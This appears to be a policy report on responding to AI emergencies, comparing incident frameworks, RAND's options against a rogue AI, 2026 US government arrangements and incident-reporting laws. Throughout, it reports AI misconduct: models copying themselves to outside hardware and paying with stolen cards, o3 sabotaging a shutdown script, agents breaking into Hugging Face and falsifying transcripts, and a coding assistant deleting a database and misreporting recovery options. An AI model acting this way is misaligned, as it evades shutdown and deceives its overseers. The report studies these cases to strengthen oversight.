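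Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by the response they justify. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 allows shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 allows widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as electricity. Responders should move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the harsher measures would cause. This is the most useful rule in the four plans because it ties the trigger to the decision about which measures to use. It still requires an early estimate of the damage, which can be badly wrong, as the official estimates of the Deepwater Horizon flow were.

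### One model, two countries

Suppose an American cloud provider notices odd traffic from a customer's account, and a lab confirms that the account is running a copy of its unreleased model. The traffic leads to a second copy at a provider abroad. The copies exchange messages and pay for their machines with stolen card details. Nobody knows whether a thief started them or the model copied itself, and nobody has reported any other harm.

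| Plan | How serious? | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Depends on whether officials think a catastrophe is possible | The lab follows its escalation protocol, tells its government and coordinates with the other country |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, since the damage is far below $1.4 billion | No emergency steps; the nearest equivalent is to cut the copies' network access and permissions |
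| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 2 as an isolated incident, possibly Level 4 if the model copied itself and hid | Raise the warning level; no containment steps |
| Gruetzemacher | Class 0, rising to Class 1 if the copies spread | Isolate both copies until a search for others is complete |

The plans differ most on urgency. On the dollar scale, this is a minor event. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines. If that is right, the first hours are the best chance to stop the copies, and the lack of damage so far is no reason to wait. Gruetzemacher also thinks a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three, so finding two copies would be a reason to look for more.

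Most of the definitions would also not apply if a thief were running the model and it did what the thief wanted, because somebody would control it. The providers would still need to take nearly the same steps, so their instructions should not depend on knowing who started the copies.

Timing is also difficult, because if the American provider acts first, the copy abroad may detect that the other has stopped responding and move. Gruetzemacher proposes agreements for simultaneous shutdowns across borders, but lists international coordination among the framework's major gaps. A reasonable interim rule would have both providers copy the disks and suspend the accounts in the same minute. If the second provider has not agreed within an hour, the first should probably go ahead alone, since one running copy is better than two. Coordination would be harder if the second country were China, because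 the request might have to go through governments.

### Stopping a model everywhere at once

If the copies spread to thousands of machines around the world, suspending accounts would no longer be enough. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures for a case like this in which the model also threatens the survival of the U.S. government or humanity. Vermeer chose measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

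The most violent plan is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The effect on data centres is very uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. The pulse could cripple electrical grids, including America's own, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate.

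The second measure is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and it would need control of nearly all of them at once.
- **The address directory.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If they all shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. A capable model could simply use the numerical addresses.
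- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as satellites and private links, so a slower connection would survive.

Any of these could interrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of factories and utilities. They would also only contain the model, so people would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

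The last measure is to use other AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue model needs. Another, a "hunter/killer", would look for copies of the model and delete them. These tools would do less harm to infrastructure than the other measures, and a hunter/killer could run on whole data centres while the rogue model had to find machines where it could. But both are speculative, and a tool with enough freedom to defeat the rogue model might itself escape control. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, to remove what is left.

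Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a model that has spread worldwide. Vermeer therefore argues that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. Vermeer assessed last resorts and deliberately left out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre, but expects those to work better wherever responders know which machines to target.

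Governments could also make those local steps less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate to cut power or networks if people might starve as a result, so stocks of food and medicine would make a shutdown easier to order. Other measures would keep a shutdown possible, such as giving power stations a physical off switch that no software can override, or building robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. These precautions would take years and a lot of money, but many would also help in an ordinary cyberattack or a long blackout.

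### Responding to something that can respond

A rogue model may read responders' messages and act before they do, so responders need phones and accounts that are not connected to the lab's login system, and a printed list of phone numbers. They also need code words, because a model can imitate a colleague's writing or voice. The equipment has to be ready beforehand, because staff cannot safely set up a secret channel using messages the model may be reading.

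Responders can also cut off their own communications. If a lab's chat service runs in the cloud region officials are about to shut down, the incident commander will lose contact with the team when the shutdown begins. An exercise would quickly reveal this problem.

Speed is a problem for Gruetzemacher's scheme in particular, because it reserves automatic circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, such as several systems driving each other out of control. When a model is deliberately resisting, people escalate step by step, and each step needs approval from someone more senior, even though delay helps the adversary most in this case. It may also be impossible to tell at first whether an incident is accidental or deliberate, a problem that Gruetzemacher acknowledges but does not resolve. It would be better to let duty staff take every Class 0 step immediately in both cases, and to require approval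 only for shutdowns that affect bystanders.

Gruetzemacher suggests that responders may need a protocol for shutting down critical infrastructure by default if they cannot reach the people who control it. That seems dangerous, because an ordinary cyberattack or a storm can also cut communications.

Cloud providers can search their own records, but some copies may run on office computers or home devices that nobody has located. Gruetzemacher accepts that shutting down infrastructure indiscriminately might then be necessary, which is a strong reason to act while the copies are still on rented machines. If it is too late for that, responders can still look for the copies' activity, such as using stolen passwords or paying for computing power.

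#### Tools that may be wrong

The AI tools that investigators depend on may be unreliable or involved in the incident. After the July attack, METR's investigators had to rely on a model that had taken part in it. A tool can also do harm without being hostile. When people questioned the coding assistant that had deleted the database, it falsely told them they could not restore the earlier version, which delayed the recovery.

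A lab that keeps another company's model for such work should test it beforehand on records whose answers investigators already know. This would catch gross errors but probably not subtle ones. A person should check the original evidence before any step that is hard to reverse, such as declaring a system clean.

The problem is likely to grow. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats incident investigation as a main part of oversight, alongside testing models and monitoring them in use. A response plan that assumes people can read a model's reasoning may therefore need revising with each new generation of models.

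Gruetzemacher warns that even a contained model might use persuasion or deception to avoid removal. A simple precaution is to bar anyone who communicates with the model from deciding whether to lift the containment.

### Is this too speculative to plan for?

No one has publicly confirmed a case in which a model escaped to outside hardware and kept itself running there. As of December 2025, the UK institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that there was not yet hard evidence of the potential for loss of control, and that many people in AI policy considered loss of control close to science fiction. They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a priority, but they do not show that the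 chance is that high.

Much of the earlier evidence came from experiments. In 79 of 100 trials run by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in follow-up tests but did not eliminate it in some models. A sceptic could reasonably object that a contrived test reveals little about what a model would do in normal use.

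The incidents of 2026 have weakened that answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies the February indicators to the July attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out without human direction. In 2025 the institute had run two exercises about a loss of control at a lab, and both suggested that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The AI Security Institute has described a smaller incident in its own testing. A model kept trying to cheat on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

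These cases show that models will sometimes break out of a test and attack outside systems, but not that a model can survive on its own. OpenAI's agents still depended on hardware that the company could switch off. An independent copy would need the weights, suitable chips and a way to pay for the chips or steal them. That is a large step, although agents that can take over a research cluster may not be far from obtaining the weights.

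The sceptical argument works best against the most expensive plans. Of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found, four end in human extinction, and it would be hard to justify rebuilding the internet on that basis. But the first steps against an escaped model are nearly the same as those against a thief running stolen weights, so a lab can justify preparing them by the risk of theft alone. Participants in RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents also wanted a response plan prepared in advance (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

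## The United States government: proposals, exercises and the 2026 task force

Researchers have urged the U.S. government since at least 2024 to prepare for AI emergencies. In autumn 2026, after models from several labs had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump signed an accord with six AI companies and set up a task force on AI. None of the arrangements announced that autumn puts anyone in command of the response to an AI emergency.

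### The 2024 proposals

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined three emergencies and examined whether federal agencies would notice them in time and know what to do:

- A lab uses its newest model to automate AI research, which then moves ten times as fast. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the leadership fears a less careful rival and refuses. Within days or months the lab loses control of the model.
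- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help, while its developer is holding back further work because the safeguards are not ready.
- A lab publishes the weights of a model whose safeguards seem sound. Within a few months somebody finds a cheap way around them, and the model helps people make biological weapons.

In 2024 the government depended mostly on the labs to warn it of an AI emergency. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their plans, their security measures and the results of safety tests. But if an engineer noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone. The government's AI Safety Institute could test a model only if the lab agreed. The government was somewhat more likely to get warning of a theft, since intelligence agencies might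 learn of a foreign state's plans before it acted.

A warning could also stall inside the government if a junior official did not know whom to tell, or a senior one did not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular interviews with lab researchers, and inspectors based inside the labs. They also wanted an emergency preparedness office, modelled on the White House's pandemic office, to write plans and alert the president.

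Their advice on the response itself is less detailed. In the scenario of runaway AI research, they want the government to halt development of the model within 48 hours, secure its weights and assemble AI and security experts. They don't say which official would order the halt or which law would allow it. In the scenarios where the weights get out, they see few options afterwards and recommend focusing mostly on prevention.

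### What became of the recommendations

Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirements, on his first day in office in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which still tests models by agreement with the labs. The table compares eight of the ten recommendations with what the government and others have publicly done.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
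|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with lab staff | No public programme |
| A hotline staffed by AI security specialists | The FBI and CISA take reports of cyber incidents; no public line specifically for AI emergencies |
| Government auditors inside labs | Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted embedded assessors, but these come from outside the government |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | No such office; the task force of October 2026 has a much broader remit |
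| Plans for specific scenarios | The AI Action Plan of 2025 provides for adding AI to CISA's incident playbooks |
| Regular drills | CISA held two exercises in 2024, and RAND began its own in 2025 |
| Government protection of model weights | Mostly left to the labs |
| A clear division of work between agencies | Partly done for cyber defence and model testing |

Regular interviews with researchers might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who held them every month could have heard in June about the behaviour that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May. The official would also have had to see why the behaviour mattered, which OpenAI's own on-call staff did not.

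The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, makes three main proposals on incidents. NIST, the federal standards agency, is to work with industry to give incident response teams standards, methods and equipment for AI. CISA is to revise its playbooks so that a department's security chief consults the department's chief AI officer and CAISI. The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre for companies and agencies to exchange warnings about AI threats.

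CISA wrote those playbooks for civilian federal agencies. The revision would help a department whose own AI system had failed or come under attack, but the playbooks do not bind labs or cloud providers.

### RAND's exercises

To learn what senior officials would need in an AI crisis, Smith and colleagues at RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The exercise was part of a series called Day After AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants played the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis.

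Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had no principals.

The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motive was unknown.

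#### Where the players stalled

Uncertainty about who was responsible delayed every group, because the best response to one culprit would have been wrong for another. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks, which would be very difficult while American forces were mobilising against China.

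Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A lab or cloud provider would take similar containment steps before it knew whether a thief or a model was behind an incident. But players who feared another attack tended to favour more aggressive action, so a government that cannot tell what is happening may also be more likely to overreact.

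All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems, and all doubted that the government could do it. The groups did not know which systems were in use or most exposed. Private companies owned most of the systems, many of the robots might have come from abroad, and players were unsure how to arrange a targeted shutdown with so many firms. Some suggested physical off switches, since an attacker could disable a switch that relied on software. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build such switches into many products.

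Two groups also discussed what to tell the public but did not reach agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials might not be able to reach companies or allies. Players in every session wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

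In the second half, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, considers unreliable against a model that has spread worldwide.

#### What the games can prove

The sessions are good evidence of what experienced people ask for in such a crisis, but not of how likely the crisis is or whether the tools they requested would work. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions, and its analysts judged from notes which issues had mattered most. RAND plans to give future players ready-made playbooks to criticise, which would better test particular plans.

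The exercise also leaves out the start of an emergency, when a standing structure matters most. Each session began with the principals already assembled and a briefing prepared for them. In a real emergency, somebody would first have to notice the attack, decide that it was serious and find out whom to call, and other people would have to act before any meeting.

The players wanted the government to be able to analyse AI attacks quickly, perhaps in partnership with labs. The slow attribution of the attack on Hugging Face has since supported this finding. With such a partnership, officials could have asked every lab in July to search its recent runs.

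### CNAS and the missing lead agency

In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assessed the government's preparations in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. The report describes the Action Plan as a solid but high-level foundation that leaves open who has the authority to carry it out.

CNAS recommends that AI companies help revise CISA's incident playbooks and join the new centre for exchanging warnings. It also calls for regular exercises among officials, companies and nonprofits, and for talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding to incidents as they unfold. It proposes a review after each incident, which would fill a gap left when the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025.

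CNAS proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. A separate working group, under the National Security Council and the White House science office, would coordinate policy on AI and national security. CAISI's testers could give officials an independent opinion of what a model can do. The government had no such independent opinion about the well during the Deepwater Horizon spill. But CAISI is a testing and standards body with no power to give companies orders, so it would be better suited to advising an incident commander than to being one.

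### The arrangements of 2026

The first major step of 2026 came on 2 June, before that summer's intrusions, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mainly about cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists its tasks and deadlines, including 30 days to prioritise the security of military and national security systems.

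The order also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and the NSA will use it to assess new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

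This could help in an emergency, because officials might already have studied a model before somebody stole it or it misbehaved. But developers take part voluntarily, and a scheme built around releases could easily have missed the experimental model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never planned to release. Assessing models also doesn't give the NSA the authority to stop one.

#### The order and accord of 29 September

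On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with company executives, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use the new term in official documents and communications. The change of name does not give anyone responsibility for managing an emergency.

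The accord is more substantial. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and by OpenAI's president. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems.
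- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The second and third layers could have caught one of the July failures, which was that OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on the test that went wrong. But all four layers deal with oversight within a company. In Mascellino's account, the reports go no further than the board, and there is no official to call and nobody assigned to command a response. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the six signatories, although either might have to cut off a model that its developer could not reach.

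#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, names four members:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
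- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would coordinate federal work to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, but he did not mention emergencies. It is also meant to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

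It is slightly unclear who leads the task force. The Associated Press story names Clayton as the head, while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads. The difference hardly matters for a policy review, but in an emergency people would need to know who had the final say.

The Force had adopted its charter by 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline is in February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the Force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This is firmer than the accord, and prompt reports would let the government act sooner. However, the Force's announced remit does not include directing the response to an incident.

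#### Guidance on test environments

In October, CISA and the NSA also issued guidance on test environments, where several of the year's intrusions began. Better isolation might have prevented some of them, so the guidance could well do more good than a command post. But the guidance is only advice to private companies and cannot give an official the authority to command.

### Should CISA have a seat?

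None of the four named members comes from CISA, and the agency's absence has become controversial. Without CISA, the task force has a member who can ask intelligence agencies about a foreign attacker, but none whose main job is to help the organisation under attack.

There are also arguments against giving CISA a seat. The Force is a small policy group whose members can consult CISA without one, and staff losses and companies' distrust have weakened the agency. These arguments are reasonable if the Force only writes a report, but weaker if labs are to report incidents to it. Its members would then need CISA to contact victims, and would do better to agree beforehand on how to pass those reports along.

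A related proposal is to designate AI as critical infrastructure. The government groups critical infrastructure into sectors such as energy, water and banking, and gives each a lead agency that shares threat information with companies and works with them to plan for emergencies. A separate AI sector would give the labs one main point of contact and a regular forum with officials. This might also help the government treat a serious incident at a lab as a national one.

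Designating AI as its own critical infrastructure sector could add another committee without solving the problem, because information technology is already a sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Lead agencies mostly coordinate and advise, and few can order a company to shut down its systems. If the government does create an AI sector, its choice of lead agency will probably matter more than the designation itself.

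### The case for voluntary cooperation

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and Vice President JD Vance praised this approach at the September event, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The June order likewise makes it national policy to improve security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Vance had argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive restrictions would paralyse a highly promising technology.

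There is a good practical case for this approach in emergencies, because officials depend on labs to report early and explain their models. An accord also takes far less time than a law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law later.

CNAS argues that voluntary sharing already faces obstacles and will probably be insufficient as transparency costs companies more. It also points out that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks for the country. CNAS therefore wants the government to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing, in case the voluntary system fails. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called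 the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties.

Both sides can find some support in the events of 2026. OpenAI paused training twice without a government order, but it was late to notify Australia of the Medicare intrusion. The administration has not relied on cooperation alone, and issued an order to Anthropic in June.

Voluntary cooperation, like unified command, suits a theft better than a dispute over whether the lab's own model is dangerous. A government can rely on cooperation after a theft and still decide in advance who would act in such a dispute and under what law.

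### A call at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a lab's duty engineer discovers that agents in a test have broken into a hospital's network. The engineer ends the test, but the agents have already copied their model to an account at an outside cloud provider, where the lab cannot switch it off, and the copy is still attacking the hospital.

The engineer should first call the cloud provider, which can suspend the account under its own contract, then warn the hospital and call the FBI and CISA, which both take reports at night. Directive 41 makes the FBI responsible for investigating the attack and CISA responsible for helping the victim. The lab's lawyers may want to discuss the FBI call beforehand, since the attack came from the lab's own model.

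The provider's night staff are not sure the caller works for the lab and refuse to act until someone in authority confirms the story. The table shows what each official could then do.

| Who | What they could order | What they could only request |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's duty officer | Nothing at a private company; the agency can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected systems | That the provider suspend the account |
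| An FBI agent | That the provider preserve its records; with a judge's warrant, a search or seizure | An immediate suspension without a warrant |
| Jay Clayton | That intelligence agencies look for a foreign attacker | Any action by the lab or the provider |
| Andrew Ferguson | Nothing that night; the FTC could ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice | Any immediate action by the lab |
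| Commerce Department officials | Limits on foreign access to the model, under export controls | A halt to a copy that an American company is hosting at home |
| The president | Steps under emergency laws, if their conditions are met; the main law on economic emergencies requires a foreign threat | A shutdown that no existing law covers |

The best outcome is probably that CISA or the FBI calls the provider back and confirms the engineer's identity. The provider would very likely suspend the account, since it has little reason to protect a customer that is attacking a hospital. This could take minutes if the night staff at all three organisations know each other's procedures, or hours if they have to work them out.

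CISA could meanwhile alert the White House, which could call together the agencies' cyber officials. The Force's direct line to Trump and Wiles might speed up a presidential decision, if someone alerted its members. But neither group has an announced power to order the provider to act.

If the provider still refused, the FBI's fastest way to compel it would probably be a warrant, which a federal judge can approve by telephone. The agent would have to convince the judge that the account held evidence of a crime, and the lab's engineer might be the only person awake who could explain why the model was attacking a hospital when nobody had told it to.

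## Incident-reporting laws and emergency shutdown powers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers report serious incidents to the government. Of the three, only the EU has given its regulator a standing power to take a dangerous model off the market. California's governor and members of Congress proposed emergency shutdown powers in November 2026, but none of these proposals is law yet.

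### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets fixed reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

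| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer report? | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Nearly the same list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
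| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, on the same condition | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure |
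| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What can the office do next? | Review the report, pass it to other officials, publish an annual summary | Write rules, enforce parts of the law, publish annual reports | Demand documents, test the model, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model |

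California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a cybersecurity breach must result in death or injury to be reportable under SB 53. The Code has no such requirement and expressly includes the theft of weights. A lab that has signed the Code must therefore report a theft to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has used the stolen copy.

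The penalties also differ greatly. New York's $3 million fine is a minor expense for a leading lab, though eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* presents the state's fines as a shock. Under the EU's rule, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could owe $900 million. California's Attorney General enforces the state's penalty, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. New York's Attorney General shares enforcement with the new office, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

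### One break-in, three clocks

Suppose a developer learns on a Monday in 2027 that its model broke into another company nine days earlier. The developer has signed the Code and sells the model in Europe. OpenAI also took nine days to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack. Reporting deadlines in California and the EU run from when the developer finds out, and this example assumes that New York's does too.

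The table shows the latest lawful date for each report. The number of days since the break-in is in brackets.

| | Nobody is hurt | The break-in injured someone, and the danger is over | More people could be hurt at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably never | Tuesday two weeks later (24 days) | The police or another suitable authority by Tuesday (10 days) |
| New York | Probably never | Thursday (12 days) | Tuesday (10 days) |
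| EU | Saturday (14 days) | Saturday (14 days) | Saturday (14 days), or Wednesday (11 days) if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted |

None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the company its model broke into. If nobody is hurt and the developer does only what these laws require, officials in Brussels will learn of the break-in within the week, but the company may never hear of it, even though it has to replace the stolen passwords.

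Counting the reporting deadline from discovery is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it gives a lab with poor monitoring more time than a lab with good monitoring. A deadline counted from the incident itself would often be impossible to meet, and no reporting deadline would have made OpenAI run its usual monitors on the July tests. The better remedy is probably to require monitoring separately.

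California's 15-day reporting deadline looks especially long next to the state's rule for hazardous chemical spills, which businesses must report immediately to the same Office of Emergency Services.

### Were the incidents of 2026 reported?

No lab's report on the 2026 incidents under these laws appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any lab filed one. New York's law was not yet in force. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and shares them with legislators and the governor, though those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reported. The state's first annual summary, due in 2027, will combine incidents and leave out names.

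In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". But the companies may well have broken no reporting law. The known intrusions of 2026 injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so in California only the rule on deception could have required the companies to report them.

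OpenAI's agents arguably met part of that rule in July, when some of them falsified their transcripts. The rule excludes behaviour that a test is designed to provoke, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. The company could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that nothing they did materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If the rule applied and the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, its report was due by 4 August. If the rule already applied to what an OpenAI team noticed in late May, the state should have received a report about a month before the break-in.

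The Code of Practice fits the July attack better because it covers cyberattacks in which a model is involved. There is some doubt about whether it applies, because only a few of the agents ran a model that was on sale. If it did, a five-day reporting deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

The definitions are thus a bigger problem than the deadlines. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to make weight theft and unauthorised access to other people's computers reportable even when nobody is killed or injured. The state would receive more reports, including some trivial ones,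 but it could handle a few dozen a year much more easily than it could prepare for emergencies without hearing about any near misses.

### Why a report is not a response

The Office of Emergency Services seems a good choice to receive these reports. It coordinates help between agencies during fires, floods and earthquakes, and runs a 24-hour warning centre. It also belonged to the partnership that created the Incident Command System. Someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined the office, so it is gaining some expertise in AI.

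But under SB 53, the office mainly receives reports. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, a report has to include only four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A responder would also want to know which systems the model entered, whether it is still running, how to recognise it and whom to call at the lab. The developer may send an amended report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

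The office must review the reports it receives. It may then forward them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not let the office inspect the model, order the developer to preserve logs or stop anything. In the most urgent cases, the first notice may not go to the office, because the developer must decide which authority is appropriate to the incident and notify it within 24 hours.

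Developers may also not have to report to California. The office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent even if that rule requires no notice to the state, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with SB 53. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but the state's emergency managers could have to rely on the federal government to tell them about an incident in San Francisco, and might never hear of it.

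Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy while trusting companies to manage the risks, so it would be unfair to call it a failed emergency plan. The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An official who had read one would at least know something about a lab's unreleased models before an emergency call.

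#### A proposal with an investigator

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system in which the receiving agency does considerably more. Ortega borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where an accident can also kill thousands of people. The proposal has three stages:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case". This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, broken down into specific claims with evidence for each.
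2. Any event that weakens one of those claims counts as an incident. The developer must notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates emergency containment if that is appropriate.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and the developer's documents. It can then require all relevant developers to fix the weakness, including those that have not had an incident.

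For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. If such a customer then uses the model to break into a bank, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to report it, whether or not the break-in did much damage. This trigger would cover near misses that SB 53 leaves out.

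The power to require changes across the industry would also suit the problem well. After the first break-in during tests run by the contractor Irregular, an investigator with that power who found the cause could have ordered all of Irregular's customers to check their test environments.

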